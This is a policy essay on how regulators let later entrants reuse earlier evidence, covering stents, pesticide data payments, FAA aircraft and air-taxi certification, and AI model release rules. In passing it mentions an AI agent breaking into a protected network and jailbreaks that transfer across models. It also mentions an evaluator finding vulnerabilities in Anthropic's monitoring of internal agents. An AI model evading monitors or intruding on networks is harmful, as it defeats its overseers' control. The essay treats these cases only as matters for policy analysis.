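*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) uses monthly hospital data from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11. A stent that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But makers had published a clinical trial for 20 percent of the stents sold solely in Europe, compared with 85 percent of those the FDA had approved.

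European doctors appear to have learned about stents from the trials that American rules required. When a stent was going through a US trial, European hospitals used it more steadily and, on average, more often. Neither change happened with stents that were not in US trials. Uncertainty about the two groups had been similar when they launched in Europe, so the trials are a more likely cause than a difference in how much there was to learn. Doctors learned almost nothing from using the stents.

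Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would maximize the combined benefit to patients, hospitals and makers. Europe could have raised that benefit by 5 to 8 percent by requiring trials at least six months longer than it did. The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. If monitoring after release were as informative as a trial and cost nothing, the gain would be 19 percent. These estimates assume that doctors would have learned as much from trials of the untested stents as from the trials that took place, and they cover only one kind of device.

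These results suggest that the more a later product differs from an earlier one, the more new evidence its maker should have to produce. A generic contains the same drug as the original, so repeating the trials would teach doctors very little. A new stent differs from earlier ones, so a trial of an earlier stent is weak evidence of how well the new one works. Letting its maker cite that trial would save months but leave doctors guessing about the effects of the differences.

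### Paying for pesticide studies

Anyone who wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and provide studies of its effects on health and the environment. A later applicant may pay to cite studies that a competitor has already submitted. This system, known as data compensation, took its present form when Congress amended the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act in 1978.

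The law combines a period of exclusivity with a duty to pay. For ten years after a pesticide with a new active ingredient is registered, competitors need its maker's permission to cite the supporting studies. Outside that period, they need no permission but must offer to pay for any study less than 15 years old. After 15 years, anyone can cite the study for free.

The two companies negotiate the price, and an arbitrator sets it if they cannot agree. The EPA doesn't hold up the competitor's registration in the meantime, so a dispute adds nothing to the approval lag. A competitor that then refuses to pay can lose its registration. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld this use of binding arbitration in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*.

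The law has no formula for the price of citing another company's studies, although the amount can affect whether a company develops a product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would spend $40 million developing a pesticide and $20 million on safety studies. A competitor would need three years and another $20 million to repeat the studies. With that head start, the company would earn $70 million before costs, for a profit of $10 million. If the competitor could cite the studies for free and enter at once, the company would earn only $50 million before costs and lose $10 million, so it would not develop the pesticide or produce the studies.

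If the competitor has to pay half the cost of the studies, the company receives $10 million and only breaks even. If the competitor pays the full $20 million, the company does as well as it would with the head start. The competitor spends as much as it would have on repeating the studies but enters three years sooner. Customers get a choice of products earlier, and no one spends another $20 million on the same studies.

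Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on such studies, challenged the system. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the data could be property under state trade secret law, and that the Constitution's ban on taking private property without compensation could therefore apply. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what protection the law guaranteed when the company submitted the data.

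From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that the submitter marked as trade secrets. Publishing those data, or using them to approve a competitor's product, could therefore be a taking. The law gave no such guarantee before that period, and after it Monsanto submitted its data knowing the new terms. Even for the protected years, the Court did not block the system, because Monsanto could seek compensation from the government afterwards. A legislature's disclosure and reuse rules are thus much less likely to be ruled a taking if it announces them before companies submit their evidence.

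The 1978 amendments also opened the safety studies to the public, but the EPA may not knowingly give them to a company that makes or sells pesticides abroad unless the original submitter agrees. Without this rule, a competitor could use the studies to register its product in a country where it would not have to pay the submitter for them. The rule restricts the competitors most able to exploit the studies while still letting residents and researchers read them.

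### Rewarding whoever produced the evidence

Rules that let later applicants rely on a particular company's evidence usually protect or pay that company. Original drug makers get years of exclusivity, pesticide companies get exclusivity and then payment, and makers of high-risk devices get six years before the FDA can use their data for other companies' devices. When evidence is only published, the protection tends to be weaker, such as redactions and limits on use, because competitors who read it still have to produce their own.

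The main exceptions are the 510(k) route and FDA guidance, which followers use for free. Charging for guidance would be difficult, since the FDA draws on many applications and nobody could say how much each contributed. But pioneers still bear the cost. Stern found that small independent companies made up 7 to 17 percent of pioneers in heart devices and 14 to 23 percent of followers, depending on the definition. The difference was only weakly significant, but it is consistent with the idea that companies short of money prefer to let others go first.

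Longer protection from competition might encourage more pioneers. In Europe, drug makers can recover some of the patent time they lose while waiting for approval, but device makers cannot. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise efforts to develop devices for Europe by about 13 percent. That estimate depends on how the modellers set up the calculation, and the extra protection would also leave users with three more years of reduced competition.

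## Aviation: private evidence, published rules and shared accident lessons

Drug and pesticide companies can eventually use a competitor's evidence to win approval, by waiting or by paying, but aircraft makers mostly cannot. Aviation authorities keep a maker's test data largely confidential, but they publish the rules they write for new designs and the lessons of accidents. A follower can therefore learn what it must prove, though usually not how the pioneer proved it.

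### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

In the United States, a new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The company first briefs the FAA and applies. The FAA then settles the certification basis, the set of rules the design must meet. In the third phase, the company proposes the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show the design meets each rule (the "means of compliance"), and the FAA decides whether they are sound. The company then prepares its factory and tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air. In the last two phases, the FAA issues the type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the manufacturing.

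The FAA's rules are public, including the special conditions it writes when existing rules don't cover a novel or unusual feature. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?* (2011) defines one as a regulation that applies to one particular aircraft design. In 2007, the FAA set special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Any maker planning to use similar batteries could read them and see roughly what the FAA would require.

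US agencies continue to publish safety information after an aircraft is approved. If an aircraft turns out to have an unsafe condition, the FAA publishes an airworthiness directive that tells owners what to fix. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates accidents and publishes its reports. Competitors can read the directives and reports for free.

Outsiders rarely see the evidence an aircraft maker submits for certification. During the FAA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, the passengers' group Flyers Rights sued for the documents behind the decision to let the plane fly again. The FAA found more than 100 documents and withheld or redacted most. Boeing argued that even the tables of contents would reveal "a roadmap to the methods, logic, and techniques" it used to win certification. A federal appeals court ruled for the FAA in *Flyers Rights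 Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2023).

The EU's courts had rejected a similar roadmap argument about drug trials. But the American case depended largely on whether Boeing customarily kept the information private, and Flyers Rights accepted that it did.

Under the federal statute in OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, a competitor also needs the holder's permission to build a new aircraft based on the pioneer's type certificate. The FAA may release engineering data without the owner's consent only if the certificate has been inactive (normally for at least three years), the FAA cannot find the owner, and the release would improve safety. This exception helps people keep old aircraft flying but does little for a company designing a rival to a current model, which must produce its own evidence.

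### The first electric air taxis

Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation are developing electric air taxis that take off like helicopters and cruise on wings like airplanes. The FAA had no standing design rules for such aircraft, which it calls powered-lift, so it wrote separate criteria for each company's aircraft and published them for comment. The dates below come from the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Joby and its counterpart (2024) for Archer.

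| | Joby | Archer |
|---|---|---|
| Application | November 2, 2018 | March 30, 2022 |
| Proposed criteria | November 8, 2022 | December 20, 2022 |
| Final criteria | March 8, 2024 | May 24, 2024 |
| Months from application to proposal | 48 | 9 |
| Months from proposal to final criteria | 16 | 17 |

Joby waited about 64 months for its final criteria and Archer about 26, but Joby spent more than three years of that time under a plan that the FAA later abandoned. The FAA had originally planned to certify these aircraft as small airplanes with special conditions, and it changed its mind only in April 2022, according to The Air Current. Archer had just applied at that point. Counted from April 2022, Joby waited about 23 months and Archer about 25. On that count Joby's work saved Archer no time, although Archer may have needed less effort to reach the same point.

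Archer's final criteria were nearly identical to Joby's, as The Air Current noted, and Archer had helped to shape them. The FAA received comments on Joby's proposal from 46 parties, including Archer and two other electric aircraft developers, Beta and Lilium. Because some commenters wanted a higher safety target, the FAA added an optional "increased performance" approval for aircraft that can still reach their destination or an alternate landing site after any failure not shown to be extremely improbable. It also dropped a proposed requirement for a bird-deterrent system. Both changes appear in both companies' final criteria. A competitor that expects to face the same rule has little reason to make it needlessly strict for the company that goes first.

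The published criteria specify what the aircraft must achieve, such as being controllable without exceptional piloting skill, but leave the means of compliance open. The FAA had not accepted any industry standards for powered-lift aircraft, so each company had to agree on its methods with the agency through issue papers, which record how the FAA and an applicant resolve certification questions. A follower could read Joby's criteria in the Federal Register but would still have to work out which tests would satisfy them.

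The FAA published draft guidance for powered-lift aircraft in general on June 12, 2024, and the final version, *Type Certification*, on July 18, 2025. Its criteria cover battery-powered aircraft with up to six passenger seats and a maximum weight of 12,500 pounds, and the FAA developed them from its experience with the recent applications. If a new design needs no additions or changes to the criteria, the FAA can skip the separate round of public comment that Joby and Archer went through. An applicant may also propose criteria from another company's approved design, which the FAA checks are still up to date. The guidance requires no payment to the pioneer and sets no waiting period. The FDA similarly wrote guidelines for medical devices after reviewing the first few, but the FAA published its guidance before certifying Joby's or Archer's aircraft.

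The guidance includes no estimate of how much time a follower will save. Warwick, in *FAA Streamlines eVTOL Certification With New Advisory Circular*, reported a forecast that new applicants would find it easier to agree on a certification basis. Skipping a 16-month comment process also doesn't bring an aircraft to market 16 months sooner, because companies keep designing and testing during that process.

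Joby's full approval lag can't yet be compared with a follower's, because Joby has not finished certification. Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, reported on November 12 that both companies were still pursuing type certificates. Joby had held its final criteria for 32 months, but it expected to spend the first half of 2027 on more company flight tests and on training FAA pilots before they could begin their formal evaluation. Archer had yet to complete a piloted transition from vertical to wing-borne flight. A follower with access to published criteria would still have to do this testing and training itself. The FAA's guidance also sets a baseline of at least 300 hours of operation to show that a powered-lift aircraft is reliable, though an applicant can replace some of the dedicated flying with bench tests if the FAA agrees.

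Joby, Archer and Beta all welcomed the guidance, according to AIN's *FAA Clears eVTOL Certification Path with Rules for Powered-lift Aircraft* (2025), even though it helps competitors that are behind them. They may expect to use it for their own later models, or think that settled rules reassure investors and passengers.

### Why airlines share their mistakes

Aviation also collects reports of errors that did no harm, so that people can learn from them before an accident happens. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in accounts of what went wrong, and NASA removes the names before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence,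 even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

Airlines run reporting schemes called Aviation Safety Action Programs with the FAA and their employees' unions. To encourage voluntary reporting, federal law protects certain safety information from public disclosure if people provide it voluntarily, according to an FAA order on these programmes. Many airlines also analyse data from their aircraft's flight recorders. Since 2007 they have pooled such data and reports through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. MITRE, a nonprofit organisation, holds the data and lets an airline compare itself with the group without seeing which competitor did what.

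Airlines gain from pooling safety data because dangerous events are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a confusing approach to one airport leads crews to descend too low once in every 200,000 flights, and that ten airlines each make 100,000 flights there a year. Each airline would have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no cases in a given year, and an airline that saw one might blame the crew. Together, the ten would expect five cases a year, with a less than 1 percent chance of seeing none, and the repeated cases would suggest a problem with the approach procedure.

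Sharing safety information also does an airline little competitive harm, because airlines compete on fares, routes and service. A competitor that learns about a badly designed runway approach cannot use the information to take the airline's customers. But an accident can hurt airlines that had nothing to do with it. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, airlines with perfect safety records on the aircraft lost the use of it too.

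The reports are voluntary, so a rise in reports about one hazard may mean only that more people have heard of it. Flying became much safer over the decades in which the reporting programmes grew, but engines, navigation and training also improved, so it is hard to tell how much the programmes contributed.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a hard test for a system in which the regulator sees the maker's evidence and the public doesn't. Tatel's opinion summarises the history. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of the 737's main competitor, and American Airlines reportedly told Boeing to move aggressively if it wanted the airline's business. Boeing put larger engines on the 737 and mounted them further forward and higher. This made the aircraft more likely to stall in certain conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this.

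Boeing persuaded the FAA that the MAX was so similar to the previous 737 that its pilots could retrain in hours on a computer or tablet. It assured the agency that the MCAS software could switch on only during an unusual high-speed turn. A Boeing employee then realised that MCAS was also activating at speeds common in ordinary flight. Boeing did not correct its assurance, and it reminded the FAA of their agreement to leave MCAS out of a report on pilot training. Pilots' manuals and training materials therefore contained nothing about it. MCAS also had a design defect that allowed a single faulty sensor reading to make it push the nose down repeatedly.

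A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, but it didn't mention MCAS. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia five months after the first, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after this second crash. Aviation's system for sharing lessons had worked quickly by most standards, but it did not prevent the second crash.

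It is less clear that publishing Boeing's certification evidence would have prevented the crashes. Boeing misled the FAA about when MCAS would activate, and a duty to publish its submissions would not have revealed what it left out of them. Outside engineers might have noticed that the software depended on one sensor, if the published documents had shown it. But the FAA's staff and the pilots needed the information most, and Boeing could have given it to them without publishing it. Airbus gained no safety or commercial advantage from the secrecy, and would probably have gained little from seeing the details of a fix for a problem specific to Boeing's engines.

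Boeing was in effect relying on its own earlier evidence. It had improved the 737 in small steps since the 1960s, and the claim that the new version was similar to the last one reduced the training it had to offer. A regulator that lets a later product rely on an earlier approval has to check the differences itself, but in this case the regulator accepted Boeing's account of the most important difference.

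Congress responded in 2020 mainly by requiring more disclosure to the FAA. Makers of large airliners must now tell the agency about any system that moves the aircraft without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. Flight manuals must describe these systems and what crews should do if one fails. Manufacturers must also report new findings that would materially change what they have submitted to the FAA, and the agency must check at several points whether changes to a system have made it novel or unusual. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the price of one airliner. The rules give competitors no access to the underlying evidence beyond what they can learn from the manuals.

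### Which parts would work for AI

AI developers have some of the same reasons to share incidents as airlines do. A serious accident with one company's model could lead officials to restrict similar models made by other companies. Companies can also repeat each other's mistakes, as they do with jailbreaks.

AI developers resemble Boeing and Airbus more than airlines. Airlines fly the same aircraft models and can discuss a hazard without revealing how anyone builds them. Airbus could keep selling aircraft while the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, and an AI developer might likewise win customers after a competitor's accident. Hospitals, banks and software firms that use the same few AI models may be the closest match to the airlines, because they would see the same failures and have no training secrets to protect.

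An AI incident report can also reveal more to competitors than an aviation one. A report that an AI agent broke into a protected network shows competitors what its developer's model can do and might encourage them to pursue the same capability, whereas a report that a crew descended too low contains nothing about how to build a better aircraft. A shared database for AI would have to describe how a safeguard failed while revealing as little as possible about the skill that defeated it. California's annual report on incidents could supply some material, but developers may have replaced many of the models involved by the time it appears.

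That difference in speed is a bigger obstacle to copying the air-taxi rules. The FAA took 16 months to finalise the proposed criteria for Joby's aircraft, which stayed recognisably the same during that time. If a regulator took that long to write criteria for one AI model, open-weight followers would already have matched the model, and the criteria would come too late unless they were general enough to apply to later models.

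The FAA based its emergency-landing requirement for air taxis on existing rules for airplanes gliding and helicopters descending without engine power, because the same physics governs all three. Engineers have no comparable theory for using test results to predict how a new AI model will behave in untested situations, so a lesson from one model's failure may not hold for its successor.

AI lacks mature standards, but so did air taxis when the FAA published the results it wanted and let each company propose how to prove it had achieved them. An AI regulator could do the same, and entrants would learn the target without seeing the incumbent's private tests. As the 737 MAX shows, the regulator would need enough access and technical skill to discover when a developer's private evidence was wrong.

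## Whether published evidence can shorten approval for AI models

An entrant can shorten its approval lag only if its model needs approval. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a law requiring general-purpose AI models to pass an official review before release, but American officials have been reviewing the most powerful models since the summer.

### Where a developer needs permission

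Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can put a general-purpose model on the market without waiting for an answer from the AI Office. Signatories of the Code of Practice send the Office a report first, but nobody has to approve it. The European Commission can later ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An entrant in Europe therefore has to spend time producing safety evidence, but doesn't have to wait for a review.

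On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gives the US government and some trusted partners up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before its public release. The order describes this access as voluntary and says it should not be read as a licensing or pre-approval system, as 高 (2026) explained in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials use a classified test of cyber skills to decide which models are covered.

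The voluntary label had little practical meaning that month. Anthropic took two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline within days of unveiling them to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, the government let it offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of defenders. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, roughly 20 so far, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the arrangement to Yicai as soft compliance, because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

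Some approval lag already exists in the United States, although no statute creates it. The two cases don't show whether the first company's experience made approval easier for the second, because the products differed and officials restricted Anthropic's models after release but OpenAI's before release.

The review also doesn't cover open-weight models, which the White House left out of the framework, so a follower that plans to publish its weights has no American review to wait for. If the review delays a closed model by 30 days, and an open-weight follower would otherwise have come out four months after it, the lag falls to three months even if the follower learns nothing.

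### A review with secret rules

The administration finished the framework for these reviews on August 1 and showed it to a selected group of companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group left out most smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

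The coalition complained that secrecy entrenches the largest companies, and the record of medical devices gives this some support. Later entrants there gained most when the FDA published guidance on what a good application should contain. A company that has been through the White House review knows what the reviewers asked for, but an entrant reading that company's system card may not even learn which tests the government ran. Published guidance would have removed the incumbent's advantage.

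The government could publish the approval procedure (what to submit, how long each step takes, who decides, and how to appeal) and keep the test tasks classified, much as CAISI already describes PortBench without releasing its contents. Developers could train a model to pass a published test, and a list of the cyber skills that worry officials might interest attackers. Those are decent reasons to keep the tests secret, but they don't apply to the procedure.

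### Three bills that would create a formal gate

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress in early December. None is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing, which affects how much an earlier developer's evidence could help a later one.

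| Proposal | Who tests | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised, Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models |

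Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Any approval lag would resemble the one for drugs more closely under this act than under the other proposals. The SAFE draft would have evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally, so the review would start earlier and might finish by the time the product was ready. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and three or four generations of followers could appear in that time.

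The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their capabilities grow. This could change the lag more than any reuse of evidence. If the limit slowed only the leading company, entrants would close the gap, but if it held every company to the same rate, the gap would stay the same.

An entrant might be able to use one set of documents for several authorities. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same figures as California's law. If a later federal law keeps those figures, a developer could base its federal submission on the assessments it already makes for the states. But the developer would be reusing its own evidence, and the incumbent would save as much as the entrant.

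How long a review takes would depend heavily on staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that requiring approval before release constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with every frontier model. It suggests that, with about five leading laboratories to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing.

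A small time saving per review can matter a great deal when reviewers are short of time. In an example with invented numbers, five laboratories each submit three models a year, and the regulator needs a month to review each model. It can review 12 of the 15, so after a year three models are waiting and a new submission waits about three months for its review to start. If familiar test methods cut each review to 0.8 months, the regulator can review all 15 and no backlog forms. Incumbents would also benefit, because their models wait in the same queue.

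### "Similarly safe or safer" models in Europe

The closest thing in AI rules to a generic drug maker's reliance on the original drug's evidence is a provision in an appendix to the Safety & Security Chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. It lets a signatory treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular systemic risk. The signatory then does not need to have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk or to publish a summary of the model report.

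The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have been through the chapter's full risk assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report submitted to the AI Office. Second, there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. Third, the signatory must have "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and into the tools and access it has. The Code assumes this visibility when the signatory developed the model itself or has all the information the signatory needs, including the model's parameters.

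The new model must then meet three conditions when compared with the reference model. Its developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. If the developer lacks enough information about the reference model, it must allow a safety margin.

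A competitor's closed model will almost never meet the visibility condition. A system card gives scores and describes safeguards, and a paying customer can test the product, but neither the card nor the testing reveals the weights or the full architecture. A cloud provider with a licence to another company's weights might already have enough information. Two companies could also exchange the information under a confidentiality agreement, but I can't see why an incumbent would agree to this with a direct rival unless it was paid, and the Code has no equivalent of the pesticide law's compulsory payments.

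Open-weight models are more promising as references because anyone can inspect their weights. However, one released after July 2025 qualifies only if its developer took it through the Code's process. Older ones qualify more easily, but they are now so far behind the frontier that a serious entrant's model would fail the benchmark condition. The provision covers only models that are no more capable than their reference, and most entrants are trying to build more capable ones.

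This leaves a company's own earlier models as the usual reference. A developer that has taken its flagship through the full assessment can release a smaller or cheaper version with less work, while a rival with an equally capable model has to complete the full assessment. The rule probably helps incumbents more than entrants. It also has the weakness that the 737 MAX exposed, because the company that wants the lighter treatment decides whether its new product differs significantly from the old one.

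Another provision of the Code requires much less information about a competitor. Signatories commit to protecting their models against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Public scores should usually be enough to show this. The rationale is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. Each strong open-weight release therefore frees developers of less capable models from this commitment for those models, without anyone having to approve the exemption.

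### Release rules that depend on competitors

Most leading developers set their own release rules in safety frameworks, which California now requires them to publish. These frameworks can delay a release, as a regulator would, by requiring certain safeguards once a model passes a threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 frameworks and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn could weaken standards across developers over time.

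The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most detailed clause, which applies when another developer releases a system with a high or critical level of a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its requirements for that capability, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what happened and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

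Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar provision. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, and it promised in that case to press the US government for regulation. The version adopted in February 2026 goes further. It drops the commitment to pause unilaterally and makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic believes it is in the lead. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser, since the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

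Meta's February 2025 framework reserves its highest risk tier for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already gives the same help, it is harder to argue that Meta's model uniquely enables the scenario.

Through these clauses, a published report can bring a release forward with no regulator involved. For example, an entrant might have finished building its model but need three more months to bring the safeguards up to its own framework's standard. The incumbent then publishes a transparency report showing a comparable capability with weak safeguards. The entrant could have slightly stronger safeguards ready in one month. If it invokes a clause like OpenAI's and the other conditions hold, it releases two months sooner.

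The report has the opposite effect if it describes strong safeguards, because the entrant then can't invoke the clause. Without a report, an entrant would struggle to confirm rigorously that safeguards were missing. It could test the competitor's product for refusals, but it couldn't see whether the competitor monitors accounts or bans dangerous users. A government evaluation might work as well as a company's own report. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks is the kind of evidence a developer would need, though the developer would also have to show that the model's skill exceeded the threshold.

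Capability evidence also matters under Anthropic's newer policy. If a company concludes from a competitor's published scores that it no longer leads, it has one fewer reason to delay its own release. So a report that describes excellent safeguards could still hasten a rival's release if the scores were high enough.

The argument for such clauses is that a careful company achieves little by holding back when the same help is available next door. That is correct if an attacker who fails with one model would also fail with the other. It is wrong if the models fail in different places. Say that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting dangerous help from the incumbent's badly protected model. An entrant with full safeguards would give help in 1 percent of cases, and one that relaxed them to stay just ahead of the incumbent in 9 percent. If the failures are independent, an attacker who tries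 both models succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9 percent

against the careful entrant, and

1 − 0.9 × 0.91 = 18.1 percent

against the relaxed one. The entrant has kept its promise to be more protective than the incumbent, and the risk is still two thirds higher than it would have been. With completely overlapping failures, it would have stayed at 10 percent in both cases. Jailbreaks often work on more than one company's model, so the truth is presumably somewhere between, and a developer that wants to use the clause ought to measure the overlap.

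Outsiders would find it difficult to dispute the developer's judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate, since the thresholds tend to rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable". California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that relaxes its safeguards under a clause it has already published would have a good defence. OpenAI at least requires itself to acknowledge such a change publicly, so others would find out.

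### Which evidence carries over to another model

An entrant can rely on an incumbent's evidence, as generic drug makers do, only if that evidence also holds for the entrant's product. Two AI models with equal test scores may have nothing else in common, and retraining a model can change how it behaves.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on threat modelling, safeguards, internal deployment, and the evaluations used to judge biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. An entrant could reuse much of the threat modelling but hardly any of the evaluation results.

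| Evidence | Does it carry over? | What the entrant must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of how someone could cause harm with a model | Largely | Check for new routes that its own model or product opens |
| Test methods | Largely | Run the tests, and check that its model hasn't trained on them |
| Safeguard designs | Partly | Build them and attack them on its own system |
| Known jailbreaks | As things to try | Find the ones that work only on its model |
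| Scores, refusal rates and signs of deception | No | Measure them again |

The distinction also applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that developers use: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The arguments about ability and about attempting harm rest on measurements of a particular set of weights, so an entrant can copy their form but has to supply all the evidence. An entrant can reuse more of the safeguards argument, although a filter that stopped a weaker model may not stop a stronger one.

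Some evidence carries over between models from one developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that if outsiders know an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, for instance because the developer distilled or fine-tuned it, they can infer what safety training it probably had. This is a reason to test the related model first for faults already found in the family, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests. The evidence doesn't help a competitor unless the competitor built its model from the developer's published weights.

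An entrant can reuse an incumbent's threat analysis and test designs, but it could also do that work while it is still building its model. Suppose an entrant spends six weeks analysing threats and designing tests, then six weeks testing the finished model and fixing the problems it finds. Borrowing could eliminate most of the first six weeks of work, but if that work overlaps with building the model, borrowing saves money and no calendar time. The incumbent's results don't help with the second six weeks.

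Running another developer's published tests also takes substantial resources. Charnock and colleagues discuss two benchmarks, RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software, which are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power and careful choices of method. A start-up may understand the instructions but lack the staff to follow them. Publishing the code and settings would help it more than publishing the scores.

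Companies could copy much more from one another's safety procedures than they do. Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. All 12 frameworks were public, and a company that adopted the best practice among them on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

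The gap was widest in governance, where the composite would score 75 percent and the median company 20 percent. In analysing and evaluating risk, the composite would score only 39 percent. Companies can borrow rules about boards and auditors from older industries, but nobody yet has a good general method for estimating the risk of a frontier model, so entrants have none to copy. These grades cover companies' written commitments, and a reviewer would still want to know whether the companies kept them.

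Published evidence can also slow approval. If one company shows that a demanding test is feasible, its competitors can no longer call that test impractical, as Stelling and colleagues observe about commitments in general. The EU's AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations of models with systemic risk, so an incumbent that publishes a better test may raise the minimum standard for the next applicant. An entrant that had planned six weeks of testing might need ten. The longer testing would produce better evidence, and an incumbent with a large testing staff might not mind delaying its competitors.

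### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders verify evidence that competitors don't see. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

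OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a report to be delayed. If the best open-weight models are only four months behind, a report delayed by two months would lose a good part of its value to the public. The delay would also keep anything the report reveals from competitors until it was less useful to them.

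Inside access can reveal things that a reader of system cards would miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could fix them whether or not anyone published the details. An entrant reading a redacted report on such work learns mostly that the problem exists and that somebody should look for it.

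This is private verification, not approval. The companies chose their assessors and set the terms, which Boeing could not do with the FAA. It could still shorten a later approval if a regulator accepted the assessors' findings as evidence. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both rely on independent verification organisations, and an assessor that already knew a company's systems would have less to learn before assessing its next model.

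METR works in both companies, so it can learn at one which tests expose real faults and use them at the other, as long as it keeps the first company's secrets. This might also speed up the second assessment, without publishing any of the first. But a mistake in METR's methods could then go unnoticed at two of the leading developers at once.

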